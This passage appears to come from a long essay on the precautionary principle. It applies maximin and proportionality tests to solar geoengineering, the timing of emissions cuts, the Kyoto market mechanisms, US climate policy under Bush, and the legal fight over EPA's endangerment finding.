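Suppose one option is worth 100 if it goes well and minus 1,000 if it goes badly, while a second is worth 40 if it goes well and 30 if it goes badly. Maximin selects the second option because 30 is better than minus 1,000. It does so even if the first option has only a one-in-a-million chance of going badly, and so is worth almost 100 on average. A person who always followed maximin would never board a plane or cross a road for pleasure, because either could kill them.

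In a 2006 article, Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases where it is reasonable. He took three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about any gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject have outcomes that they could not accept.

Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, so a disaster that is merely imaginable does not count. He called the result the Core Precautionary Principle.

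Sunstein's objection is then much weaker. If both action and inaction could lead to something unacceptable, the conditions do not hold and the principle does not apply. This makes the principle incomplete but not contradictory. The drawback is that it applies less often than many of its supporters would like.

Climate change in 1992 met some of the conditions. The IPCC gave a range for climate sensitivity without attaching probabilities to it, and warming at the top of that range was a realistic and very bad outcome. The condition about gains was harder to meet. A rich country could perhaps give up some growth without much regret, but a poor country in which most homes had no electricity had a great deal to gain from a coal power station, so it could reasonably reject maximin.

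Philosophers also disagree about why anyone should focus on the worst case. One explanation is a dislike of unknown probabilities, which fits Gardiner's requirement that reliable probabilities be unavailable. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) prefers the explanation that people may reasonably give more weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds. On that view, the worst case can get extra weight without being the only consideration. This would make the principle less brittle, though someone would have to decide how much extra weight is reasonable.

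The philosopher Daniel Steel treats a precautionary rule as having three parts: how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what the remedy is. He requires the remedy to be proportionate to the threat. An important part of proportionality is consistency, which means that a rule must not recommend both for and against the same remedy. If several remedies meet these requirements, he prefers the cheapest.

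One strong form of precaution is the rule that governments should restrict any activity that could plausibly lead to catastrophe. In 1992, this rule would have justified restricting the world's coal power stations. It would also have ruled out closing all of them within a year, because that could itself plausibly have led to catastrophe. A gradual limit on emissions would have been allowed, since it would have been expensive but not catastrophic. Sunstein is right that every option carries some risk, but not every option carries a plausible risk of catastrophe.

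Much depends on the word "plausibly". If a bare possibility is enough, no measure passes, because an opponent can imagine even a small carbon tax leading to economic collapse and then war. If the standard of evidence is very high, the rule hardly ever applies. Under Steel's requirements, people must apply the same standard to the threat and the remedy, but they still have to agree on that standard.

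In its 2000 guidance on the precautionary principle, the European Commission also asks for proportionality and consistency, but it means something different by consistency. As the OECD explains, a measure should be consistent with measures the authorities have already taken in similar cases. A government could meet that requirement with a series of remedies that were all worse than the dangers they addressed.

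### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering tests both replies because the remedy and the problem it addresses are both dangerous. It means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, and most proposals would do this by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. Volcanic eruptions show that such particles can cool the Earth. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. Scientists are much less sure how years of spraying would affect rainfall and the ozone layer. If a large programme stopped suddenly, most of the warming it had offset would return quickly.

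Both supporters and opponents of the research cite Article 3.3. The legal scholars Jesse Reynolds and Floor Fleurke argued in 2013 that precaution could support research, including field trials. Supporters can point out that Article 3.3 covers measures against the harmful effects of climate change as well as its causes. They can also cite its cost-effectiveness condition, because spraying particles would probably be cheap compared with replacing the world's energy system.

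Opponents reply that spraying is itself a threat of serious or irreversible damage, and that it does nothing about the build-up of greenhouse gases. These worries are reasonable, but Article 3.3 offers them little support, because its rule about delay protects measures against climate change and does not require anyone to hold back a risky one. A 2010 decision by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity is a stronger text for opponents. Citing the precautionary approach, the parties called for no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for it, with an exception for small studies in controlled settings.

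Gardiner's principle doesn't clearly settle whether to use geoengineering on a large scale, because severe warming without it and a sudden failure of the programme might both be unacceptable. But a small experiment poses little physical danger, and ignorance could be harmful in an emergency. Maximin would therefore favour the research, unless the worst realistic outcome includes governments using the research as an excuse to stop cutting emissions.

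Steel's consistency requirement gives a more definite answer about large-scale use. If a plausible route to catastrophe is enough to justify action against climate change, and spraying has one too, the rule cannot justify spraying. Lauren Hartzell-Nichols, a co-author of the 2004 critique of the Wingspread wording, reached a similar conclusion in 2012. She argued that a technique that threatens catastrophe cannot be a precaution against another catastrophe, and that research is appropriate only if it aims to find out whether a safer form exists.

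One proposed experiment shows how much of the dispute is about politics. Researchers at Harvard University planned to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. In 2021 they wanted to test the balloon in northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that the project could have irreversible social and political effects and weaken efforts to end the use of fossil fuels.

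Almost nobody thought the balloon was physically dangerous, so the uncertainty was about where the research would lead. Gardiner would ask whether the feared outcome was realistic and Steel whether it was plausible, but answering either question requires a political forecast that neither test provides. The project's advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until the researchers had consulted the public in Sweden, and it would probably have done the same without Article 3.3. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without releasing any particles.

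## The cost-effectiveness condition and the 1990s dispute over when to cut emissions

Supporters of solar geoengineering cite the cost-effectiveness condition in Article 3.3 because spraying particles looks cheap. But a policy is cost-effective only relative to a goal, and the convention's goal is to stabilise the concentration of greenhouse gases. Spraying does not reduce that concentration, so by this test it isn't cost-effective, however little it costs.

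### Cost-effectiveness and cost-benefit analysis

Suppose a country has decided to cut its emissions by 100 million tonnes a year. It could cut 40 million tonnes by capturing landfill gas at $5 a tonne, 40 million by insulating houses at $20, and 40 million by replacing coal power stations at $60. A cost-effectiveness analysis only finds the cheapest way to meet the target, which here is to capture all of the landfill gas, insulate all of the houses and replace half of the power stations, at a total cost of $2.2 billion a year.

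In a cost-benefit analysis, the economist also asks whether 100 million tonnes was the right amount to cut. If each tonne does $15 of damage, capturing landfill gas is the only measure worth its cost, and the country should cut 40 million tonnes, but if each tonne does $100, it should do everything on the list.

Cost-benefit analysis needs an estimate of climate damage, and in the 1990s the estimates were poor. According to the IPCC's *Stabilization of Atmospheric Greenhouse Gases* (1997), studies put the yearly cost of 2.5°C of warming at 1–1.5% of national income in developed countries and 2–9% in developing ones. Most of the research covered the United States and other rich countries, and economists extrapolated from it to the rest of the world. They also had to put a price on human lives and lost species, which some people rejected on ethical grounds. Governments agreed only to cost-effectiveness,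 so they did not have to settle on a damage estimate or decide whether to price lives and species.

When a country has a fixed goal, the cost-effectiveness condition limits how its government acts, but not whether it acts. If the country has to cut emissions by 100 million tonnes and the cheapest plan includes insulating houses, a minister who refuses to insulate them because it is "not cost-effective" is wrong. If the country has no goal, "not cost-effective" just means "too expensive", and nobody can prove the minister wrong.

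Article 2 of the convention set no numerical goal. Developed countries accepted numerical limits on their emissions only in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which the United States later rejected. Until then, a reluctant government could cite the cost-effectiveness condition as a reason to do very little, although governments had written it as a rule about how to pursue the goal.

The IPCC calls a measure "no-regrets" if its other benefits, such as lower fuel bills and cleaner air, at least cover its cost. A government should take such measures even if climate change turns out to be harmless, so they need no precautionary argument. The panel thought that significant no-regrets measures were available, and it gave three reasons for going further: the expected damage from climate change, people's aversion to risk, and the precautionary principle.

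### The price of acting early and the price of waiting

A government can work out whether early action is likely to be worth the money even if it does not know how serious a threat is. Suppose that cutting emissions now costs 10, followed by another 30 later if the threat proves severe. Waiting costs nothing if the threat proves mild, but 100 if it proves severe, because the country then has to rush its response.

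| | Threat proves mild | Threat proves severe |
|---|---|---|
| Cut now | 10 | 40 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 |

If *p* is the probability that the threat is severe, cutting now costs 10 + 30*p* on average and waiting costs 100*p*. Cutting now is cheaper when *p* is greater than 10/(100 − 30), or about 14%. At a probability of 20%, cutting now costs 16 and waiting costs 20. At 10%, waiting is cheaper, costing 10 rather than 13.

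The threshold depends heavily on both the cost of early cuts and the cost of a rushed response later. If early cuts cost 18 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to about 26%, and a government that puts the probability at 20% should wait. With early cuts still at 10, the threshold would be 50% if a rushed response cost 50 instead of 100. If it cost 40, early action would never be cheaper.

The threshold also depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which economists mark down a cost for each year it lies in the future. If the later costs in the original example fall due in 20 years, a discount rate of 3% raises the threshold from 14% to 26%, and a rate of 5% raises it to 38%. Two governments that agree about all the science could therefore still disagree about whether to wait, because they use different discount rates.

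A government that refuses to act until it is certain of a severe threat in effect sets its threshold for acting at 100%. Article 3.3 is meant to prevent this mistake, and the example shows how much it can cost. But a government that waits because the probability is only 10% is basing its decision on cost, which the article allows.

Research is valuable in this example, but it is a poor reason for delay. At a probability of 20%, a perfect forecast today would let the government cut emissions only if the threat was severe. This would reduce its average spending from 16 to 8, so the forecast would be worth up to 8. Waiting costs 20 and provides the same information only after the chance to make cheap cuts has passed.

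All of this requires at least rough figures for the costs and the probability. Economists had some for climate change in the 1990s, but figures for the cost of restricting advanced AI are largely missing.

### Irreversibility and the prospect of better science

Economists had studied a related problem since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked how a government should decide whether to do something that it could not undo after learning more.

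Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam worth 12. The valley is worth either 0 or 20, with equal chances, and biologists will know which in a few years. Since the valley is worth 10 on average, building now gains 2. If the government waits, it can build the dam only if the valley proves worthless. It then gains 12 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 6 on average, minus whatever the country loses by getting its electricity later. Before subtracting that loss, waiting gains 4 more than building now. Economists call this value of keeping the choice open a quasi-option value, and it exists even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks.

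Irreversibility is a reason both to cut emissions early and to wait. Carbon dioxide in the air is somewhat like the flooded valley in being hard to reverse, which seems to favor early cuts. Money spent on early cuts is also hard to recover, which favors waiting. The economist Charles Kolstad pointed out that a country that invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low cannot instantly get rid of the equipment.

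Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out when the prospect of better science justifies more prevention now. In their model, people consume a product that may prove toxic, and they do so in two periods. Part of what they consume in the first period remains in the environment, so any harm depends on consumption in both periods. The economists compared two societies that have the same beliefs about the danger today, but in only one will researchers learn more before the second period. They asked which society should consume less in the first period.

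The prospect of better information has two opposite effects on how much a society consumes now. The society will be able to consume freely if the substance proves harmless and sparingly if it does not, so it can expect to be better off and has less reason to hold back now. But its future also becomes more variable, because the news may be very bad, and people tend to save more when their future is less predictable.

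The second effect is larger only if people are prudent enough, where prudence means how strongly they save against future risks. For a utility function *v*, which measures how much people value consumption, absolute risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and absolute prudence is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. Better science justifies more prevention now only if *P* is at least 2*A*.

Economists often assume that *v*(*c*) = *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ is relative risk aversion. Then *A* is γ/*c* and *P* is (γ + 1)/*c*, so the condition holds only if γ is no more than 1. Someone with a γ of exactly 1 is indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin toss that would either double or halve their income. Most people would probably refuse that bet, which implies a γ above 1. In this model, a society of such people should do less prevention now if it expects better science than if it doesn't, though it might still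 do a great deal.

Gollier and colleagues illustrated this with a numerical example. With a γ of 0.5, the prospect of good information cut early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if people could not remove the substance later. With a γ of 2, early consumption rose if people could remove the substance later. With a γ of 1, it did not change. Many climate models used a γ of 1, which may be why their builders found that learning made little difference to how much countries should cut at first.

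Adding irreversibility strengthens the case for prevention when *P* is at least 2*A*, but otherwise the two effects can oppose each other. The economists also doubted that people would ever want to remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emitted. That judgement now looks mistaken, since many later plans for limiting warming depend on doing so.

In *Option Value and Precaution*, two of the three economists, Gollier and Treich, later concluded that the argument from irreversibility has a weak economic basis once one considers the other effects. Article 3.3 is thus stricter than this theory in one respect. Under the article, a government should not use incomplete science as a reason for delay, but in some circumstances an economist would agree with a government that cuts emissions a little less now because it expects to know more soon.

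### Wigley's later cuts and the reply

The practical dispute was about when to cut emissions. IPCC scientists had drawn paths along which the concentration of carbon dioxide, then about 360 parts per million (ppm), would level off at various levels from 350 to 750 ppm. On these paths, emissions fell below their expected trend immediately. The scientists had not assessed whether this was a realistic way for the world to move away from fossil fuels.

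Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations*, drew new paths to the same levels. Emissions followed the trend until 2000 or later and then fell faster. The IPCC gave four reasons why such a path might cost less:

- **Equipment:** power stations and factories last for decades, and replacing them early is expensive.
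- **Technology:** low-carbon equipment should become cheaper.
- **Discounting:** a cost counts for less if it falls later.
- **The carbon budget:** oceans and plants have more time to absorb carbon that people emit early. The later path to 550 ppm allowed 990 billion tonnes of carbon emissions between 1991 and 2100, compared with 870 billion on the earlier path.

Technological progress and discounting together greatly reduce the present cost of postponed emissions cuts. If cuts become 1% cheaper each year and the discount rate is 5%, a 20-year delay lowers the present cost of a $100 cut to about $31.

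The argument for later cuts was much weaker under a strict ceiling. At 450 ppm, the later path allowed total emissions of 650 billion tonnes instead of 630 billion, and global emissions had to start falling very soon on either path. Later cuts also meant faster warming at first. Until about 2050, the choice between the two paths affected the climate as much as the choice of ceiling did.

Many readers took the 1996 paper as advice to do nothing. Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha Duong (1998) pointed out that the paper had warned against this reading, and that action is different from abatement, which means reducing emissions. A country whose emissions are still rising can fund research and make its next power stations cleaner. Without such preparation, the steep cuts on the later path would be extremely expensive.

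Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997) replied in the same journal, *Nature*, with *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*. They objected that nobody knew which ceiling governments would eventually need, and that existing models understated how hard it would be to change the energy system quickly.

Existing models had in effect assumed that the energy system takes about 20 years to change, roughly the average life of cars, appliances and power stations. Ha-Duong and colleagues thought 40 to 60 years was more realistic. Buildings and roads last longer than power stations, and new energy sources had typically taken about 50 years to grow from 1% to 50% of their potential.

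In their model, the cost of abatement in any year is proportional to *x*² + *D*²*A*². Here *x* is the share of emissions that the world avoids, *A* is the change in that share since the previous year, and *D* is the number of years the energy system takes to change. The first term is the cost of keeping emissions down, and the second is the cost of changing the share avoided. If *D* is 50, increasing the cut by one percentage point a year adds as much to the year's cost as keeping emissions 50% below the trend. Because the second term is squared, making the same change in half the time doubles the total cost of adjustment.

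They calculated the cheapest way to stay below each ceiling, using values of 20 and 50 years for *D* and discount rates of 3% and 5%. They then repeated the calculation assuming that governments would not learn the ceiling until 2020 and that it was equally likely to be 450, 550 or 650 ppm. The cuts are relative to the trend and exclude no-regrets measures.

| Ceiling | Cheapest cut by 2020 | Extra cost of starting in 2020 instead of 1997 |
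|---|---|---|
| 450 ppm, known from the start | 19–24% | 25–72% |
| 550 ppm, known from the start | 3–7% | 2–10% |
| 450, 550 or 650 ppm, unknown until 2020 | 9–14% | Not calculated |

If everyone knew that the ceiling was 550 ppm, Wigley and colleagues were largely right, since waiting until 2020 added no more than 10% to the cost. When the ceiling was uncertain, larger early cuts were cheaper, even though the average ceiling was still 550 ppm. With a *D* of 50 and a discount rate of 5%, the cheapest cuts by 2020 were 20%, 4% and 3% for the three known ceilings, an average of 9%, and 11% for the unknown ceiling. The extra early cuts were worth paying for because switching late to the strictest path was so expensive.

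The cheapest cut also depended on when governments would learn the ceiling. With the same *D* but a discount rate of 3%, the cheapest cut by 2020 was 14% if they would learn it that year and 21% if they would not learn it until 2035. If they never expected to learn it, they would have to plan for 450 ppm and cut 24%. The prospect of earlier knowledge justified smaller cuts, as it often does in the model of Gollier and colleagues. But even if governments would learn the ceiling in 2020, the cheapest cut was twice as large as for a known ceiling of 550 ppm.

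These figures depend on debatable assumptions. The one-in-three chance of a 450 ppm ceiling was a judgement, and so was the date when the correct ceiling would become known. In *Fixing global carbon emissions*, Yohe and colleagues criticised other such studies because their near-term results rested on "arbitrary assumptions" about when knowledge would improve. Ha-Duong and colleagues also treated each ceiling as absolute, so their model did not allow a country to exceed it slightly and accept the damage.

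Another disagreement was about the source of new technology. In the models behind the case for later cuts, technology improved at the same rate with or without limits on emissions. If limits encourage companies to invent cleaner equipment, early cuts look better, but the effect may be small. Schwoon and Tol later modelled both slow-changing energy systems and learning from experience, and found that the learning had little influence on early cuts and might even reduce them. If experience will make later cuts cheap, that is a reason to postpone more of them.

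Ha-Duong and colleagues had the better argument for the conditions of 1997, because governments did not know the ceiling. The difference between the two sides was substantial, but smaller than the quarrel suggests. On the 1997 figures, accounting for uncertainty raised the cheapest cut by 2020 from 3–7% to 9–14%.

Article 3.3 could not settle the dispute because both sides could cite it. Supporters of later cuts could point to its wording on the lowest possible cost, and supporters of earlier cuts could point to its rule against postponing measures for lack of full scientific certainty. Ha-Duong and colleagues noted that the convention left its objective in Article 2 undefined and based the rest of their case on costs and probabilities, so they would have reached the same result without the paragraph on precaution.

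### Joint projects and the 1995 conference

Governments can also save money by choosing where to cut. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so the cheapest plan for the world is to make the cheapest cuts first, whichever country they are in. This approach is easier to defend than delay because it need not let emissions rise in the meantime.

In the early 1990s, the main proposal of this kind was joint implementation, in which a government or company in one country pays for a project that reduces emissions in another. For example, a Norwegian company might pay a Polish factory to replace its coal boiler with a gas one. The *Study to develop practical guidelines for "Joint Implementation"* linked the idea directly to the cost-effectiveness condition in Article 3.3. Countries that had already cut pollution a lot might face the highest costs for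 further cuts, especially if a treaty required every country to cut by the same percentage.

Critics suspected that rich countries wanted to avoid changing their own habits. When Germany promoted joint implementation during the negotiations, several governments called it an attempt to lure developing countries into solving the North's problem. India Environment Portal's *Germany tries to pass the buck* quotes Mauricette Steinfelder, of the French environment ministry, who denied that cuts in developed countries were very expensive. Steinfelder argued that the real obstacle was the political difficulty of asking people to travel less.

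The most difficult question was whether the country that paid for a project could count the emissions savings towards its own commitments. Measuring those savings was also a practical problem, because it required an estimate of what would have happened without the project. The secretariat discussed this in the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Criteria for Joint Implementation* (1994). If the Polish factory was about to buy a gas boiler anyway, the Norwegian money would not have reduced emissions. The secretariat suggested that a project with a reasonable financial return might count as business as usual. This is in tension with cost-effectiveness, because the cheapest projects are the ones that companies are most likely to carry out without help.

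In February 1995 the United States, with support from Japan, Australia and Canada, proposed a trial period (*INC-11 Highlights*, 1995). The first Conference of the Parties agreed to one in Berlin that April. Developing countries could take part if they wished, the money had to be additional to existing aid, and no country would receive credit for the emissions savings. The last condition met the main objection but removed much of the incentive to invest.

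Article 3.3 had some influence on the decision. According to the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its First Session* (1995), joint projects should contribute to "cost-effectiveness in achieving global benefits" and could cover "all relevant sources, sinks and reservoirs". Both phrases come almost unchanged from Article 3.3, although the parties did not cite it. The secretariat's 1994 note also began by quoting the last sentence of Article 3.3, which allows countries to cooperate.

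But the legal basis was Article 4.2, which the parties cited at the start of their decision. It expressly allows developed countries to carry out their policies jointly with others, and it required the conference to decide on criteria. The parties could have set up the same trial without Article 3.3, though they might have described it a little differently.

The precautionary half of Article 3.3 had even less visible effect in Berlin. The parties also had to decide whether developed countries' commitments were adequate. The climate's response was still uncertain, and the measure under discussion was a new round of negotiations on emission limits for the years after 2000. The parties concluded that the commitments were "not adequate" and began the negotiations. In their decision, known as the Berlin Mandate, they cited Article 3 as a whole but singled out Article 3.1, on fairness and the duty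 of developed countries to take the lead. They quoted Article 3.1 in full and did not mention precaution.

The parties would probably have reached the same decision without Article 3.3, because Article 4.2 already required the review and the convention's only dated aim was about to expire. Precaution may still have influenced some delegates, and the decision was consistent with it.

### Kyoto's market mechanisms

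In the Kyoto Protocol, governments finally allowed countries to count savings made elsewhere. They created three mechanisms:

- **Emissions trading:** a developed country that emits less than its limit can sell the unused part to another developed country.
- **Joint implementation:** a developed country can earn credits from a project in another developed country, whose own allowance shrinks by the same amount.
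- **The clean development mechanism:** a developed country can earn credits from a project in a developing country, which has no emission limit.

Suppose cutting one more tonne of emissions costs $100 in one country and $20 in another. If the first country pays the second $50 to make the cut instead, the first saves $50 and the second gains $30. Total emissions are the same as without the trade. Such a trade is cost-effective in the strict sense, which was possible because the protocol had fixed the goal.

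The clean development mechanism was riskier for the climate because the host country had no limit on its emissions. If a project earns credits for a million tonnes it didn't save, the buyer can emit a million tonnes more without a matching cut elsewhere. The best-known example involved factories that made the refrigerant HCFC-22. They also produced a waste gas, HFC-23, which the protocol's accounting rules treated as 11,700 times as powerful as carbon dioxide. Destroying HFC-23 cost very little and earned valuable credits, so some factories had a reason to make more refrigerant in order to have more waste gas to destroy. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

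Trading between countries with limits also had a weakness. Industry in Russia and Ukraine had shrunk so much since 1990 that both countries had large unused allowances to sell. A buyer could meet its target cheaply by buying them, even though nobody had reduced emissions to address climate change.

The mechanisms closely follow the second half of Article 3.3. They let interested countries cooperate, cover several gases and economic sectors, and direct money to the cheapest cuts. Governments declared in the protocol's preamble that they were guided by Article 3 of the convention, but they didn't specify a paragraph, and the protocol doesn't mention precaution.

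Article 3.3 gave supporters of carbon markets a respectable text to cite, and it may have made such markets harder to dismiss as a way of escaping responsibility. But it was probably not decisive. The United States had run a successful domestic market in sulphur dioxide permits since 1995, and its negotiators wanted a similar one for greenhouse gases because it would make any emission limit cheaper to meet.

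## The United States and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol included emissions markets largely because American negotiators had asked for them. The markets lowered the cost of meeting emission limits, but the United States never ratified the protocol. It had, however, accepted Article 3.3 as one of the original parties to the 1992 convention, which the Senate approved in October of that year, as Wirth notes in *The International and Domestic Law of Climate Change* (2015).

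Article 3.3 did little to restrain the United States. George W. Bush and Donald Trump, the two presidents who turned against climate agreements, justified their official decisions mostly on grounds of cost, fairness, national interest and the limits of domestic law. Article 3.3 does not bar any of these as a reason for delay.

### The targets of 1997

In Kyoto in December 1997, developed countries agreed to cut their combined emissions to at least 5% below the 1990 level, on average over 2008 to 2012. The American target was a 7% cut. Unlike the convention's aim for 2000, these limits would bind every country that ratified the protocol.

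Scientists still could not say how much warming to expect, but they had better evidence that people were already causing some. In its second assessment, completed in late 1995, the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. Governments had already agreed in Berlin that April to negotiate new limits on emissions, but had left open whether the limits would be binding. The IPCC's finding may help to explain why they became binding. In July 1996 the United States announced that it would support binding targets, and most ministers at that year's conference endorsed the assessment as a basis for stronger action. Wirth writes that the IPCC's first two assessments provided much of the scientific basis for the convention and the protocol.

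The case for Article 3.3 as a cause is weaker. The protocol's preamble refers only to Article 3 as a whole, and governments in Berlin had cared most about that article's paragraph on fairness. Precaution may have made it harder to insist on proof, since the IPCC's finding rested on a balance of evidence, which is far short of full certainty. But governments would probably have accepted that finding as sufficient without Article 3.3.

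Bargaining, rather than the finding or the principle, determined the size of the Kyoto cuts, which were far too small to stop carbon dioxide from building up. The European Community accepted a cut of 8% and Japan one of 6%, while Australia won the right to increase its emissions by 8%.

In July 1997, before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that would seriously harm its economy, or one that limited developed countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period. Neither condition concerned scientific uncertainty. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, where it would have needed a two-thirds majority.

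### Bush's letter to the senators

On 13 March 2001, two months after taking office, Bush replied to four Republican senators who had asked about Kyoto and about regulating carbon dioxide. He announced two decisions in the letter, which the White House published as *Text of a Letter from the President* (2001). He used its well-known phrase, "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge", only about the second decision.

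Bush decided to oppose Kyoto, citing the same two reasons the Senate had given in 1997. He also decided not to require power stations to limit their carbon dioxide emissions, although he had promised such limits during his election campaign.

| Reason in the letter | Decision it supported | Comparison with Article 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to the US economy | Opposing Kyoto | Cost is a legitimate consideration |
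| Exemption of "80 percent of the world", including China and India | Opposing Kyoto | No rule on the point, though policies should be comprehensive |
| Higher electricity prices during an energy shortage | No limits for power stations | Cost is a legitimate consideration |
| Carbon dioxide is not a "pollutant" under the Clean Air Act | No limits for power stations | A question of domestic law |
| Incomplete knowledge of the causes of climate change and the solutions to it | No limits for power stations | Close to the excuse that the paragraph rules out |
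| No commercially available way to remove and store carbon dioxide | No limits for power stations | Mainly a matter of cost |

Bush's economic argument went beyond the cost-effectiveness condition, because he objected to the cost of the goal itself. The campaign group Environmental Defense called Kyoto a "cost-effective framework" in *Bush Climate Treaty Rejection Alienates Allies, Jeopardizes Planet*. Both could be right, since the cheapest way to meet a demanding target can still be expensive.

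Bush's complaint about developing countries has some support in the second half of Article 3.3. A policy that leaves out China and India is not comprehensive, and it misses many of the cheapest emissions cuts, although the clean development mechanism was meant to recover some of them. But under Article 3.1, developed countries should take the lead, and in Berlin the United States had agreed that the new talks would not add commitments for developing countries. Bush rejected a bargain that his predecessor's government had accepted, though it was not part of Article 3.3.

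Only the letter's phrase about scientific knowledge seems to conflict with the rule against delay, but Bush used it to strengthen another argument. He wrote that the government must be careful not to harm consumers, and that this was "especially true" given the gaps in the science. He also mentioned uncertainty about solutions, which is a slightly better reason to hesitate than uncertainty about causes, because a measure that may not work is hard to call cost-effective.

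Without the phrase, Bush would very likely still have refused the limits, because he had two other reasons: electricity prices and his reading of the Clean Air Act. At a press conference on 29 March, he attributed the same decision to the energy crisis, saying that power companies would have had to switch to natural gas and that the country lacked the infrastructure to supply it (American Institute of Physics, *Global Climate Change*, 2001).

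Bush's supporters soon applied the phrase to Kyoto too. Coon (2001), in *Why President Bush Is Right to Abandon the Kyoto Protocol*, listed incomplete scientific knowledge among Bush's reasons for refusing the treaty. This made Bush's case against Kyoto seem to rest more on scientific doubt than it had in the letter.

### Acting while uncertain

Bush discussed the science at greater length on 11 June 2001, in the speech published as *Remarks on Global Climate Change*. He accepted that the world had warmed by 0.6°C in a century and that the rise in greenhouse gases was due largely to human activity. He then said that scientists did not know how much of the warming was natural, how far and how fast the climate would change, or what level of warming would be dangerous.

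Bush still supported acting before the science was settled. He said that "while scientific uncertainties remain, we can begin now", which is close to the rule in Article 3.3. He also promised to work within the UN framework and towards the convention's goal of stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations. His objections to Kyoto were again mainly its cost and the exemption of China and India. He added that the protocol ignored soot and low-level ozone, and that its targets were "arbitrary and not based upon science".

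That last objection comes closest to using scientific uncertainty as an argument against the protocol. Bush was right that no scientist had derived the Kyoto targets from a known danger level. But if governments had to know that level before accepting any target, they would have postponed targets indefinitely, and Article 3.3 was written to discourage this kind of delay.

Bush mostly proposed research into climate science and cleaner technology. After his June speech, David Sandalow, a former Clinton official, complained that Bush had criticised Kyoto without offering an alternative. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Turns His Back on Global Warming Treaty*, Sandalow said this left other countries to go ahead without the United States or to delay while it made up its mind. In February 2002 Bush added a voluntary goal of cutting emissions per dollar of national income by 18% in ten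 years. If the economy grew by 3% a year, it would be 34% larger by then, and total emissions would be about 10% higher even if the goal were met.

### The American defence

A defender of the US position would argue that the word "should" in Article 3.3 encourages governments to act but does not oblige them. The United States had worked to soften Article 3 in 1992, so the other parties knew what it was accepting. According to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, it had also insisted that the aim of returning to 1990 emissions should not be legally binding. The defender would conclude that the United States, having taken such care to avoid binding limits in 1992, had not promised to accept them five years later.

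The defender would then argue from the condition about cost. If American factories faced limits and Chinese ones did not, some production might move to China, and the United States would pay a great deal for a small global benefit. Finally, Article 3.3 does not prescribe a particular measure. A government that pays for research and encourages cleaner technology is taking some precautions, even if it rejects the ones other governments prefer.

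Most of this is sound as a legal defence. Wirth disagrees on the first point, arguing that the principles in Article 3 are general but "nonetheless binding" because they are in a treaty. Even if Wirth is right, a duty to be guided by precaution does not oblige a country to join a protocol. The argument about cost is less convincing, because the condition is about how to pursue a goal and Bush did not offer another goal of similar ambition.

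Harris (2008), in *Derogating the Precautionary Principle*, accepts that the United States had a precautionary policy but calls it "utilitarian", because it gave most weight to cost and relied heavily on adapting to climate change. Harris argues that such a policy might be justified if the climate changes gradually, but if it changes abruptly, adaptation may come too late and the country will regret not having cut its emissions. Harris also blames the degree of scientific certainty that the United States demanded before it would accept Kyoto's limits, though Bush put more weight on cost and on China and India in his own statements.

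Other governments had little means of enforcing Article 3.3. Under Article 14 of the convention, a party can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both sides have accepted the court's jurisdiction, and the United States had ended its general acceptance in the 1980s. A party can ask for a conciliation commission instead, but the commission can only make recommendations. In 2002 the Pacific island state of Tuvalu announced it was considering a case against the United States and Australia, but did not bring one. The United States later argued before the International Court for a narrow view of states' climate duties.

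### A domestic rule about uncertainty

American courts held the government to a rule much like Article 3.3, but it came from a domestic statute, the Clean Air Act. The Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate pollution from new vehicles if, in the agency's judgment, the pollution "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Congress chose this wording in 1977 so that the agency could act before anyone had proved harm.

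In 2003 EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. It argued that they were not air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, as Bush had written of carbon dioxide in his letter, and that regulating them would be unwise even if they were, partly because the science was uncertain. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The majority held that the agency could not avoid its duty just by pointing to uncertainty. It could decline to make a finding only if the uncertainty was so profound that the agency could not form a reasoned judgment.

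The Clean Air Act imposed a stronger restraint than Article 3.3. It required EPA to regulate once it found a danger, and states could sue if the agency refused for a bad reason. The bar on using uncertainty as an excuse probably changed a decision in this case because it was attached to a duty that a court could enforce.

EPA made its endangerment finding in December 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* explains that such a finding must address both the danger and whether the emissions contribute to it. EPA found that six greenhouse gases endangered health and welfare, and that American vehicles, which produced about 4.3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, contributed to the danger. *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), a legal analysis of the finding's repeal, reports that EPA issued the first vehicle standards in 2010 and has revised them many times since.

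### The repeal of the finding

The repeal began with a challenge to the science. In July 2025 the Energy Department published a report in which five researchers argued that the dangers of human-caused climate change were overstated. EPA cited their work when it proposed the repeal in *Reconsideration of 2009 Endangerment Finding and Greenhouse Gas Vehicle Standards* (2025), published on 1 August. As one ground for the repeal, EPA proposed that it could replace the 2009 finding with a new judgment about the science.

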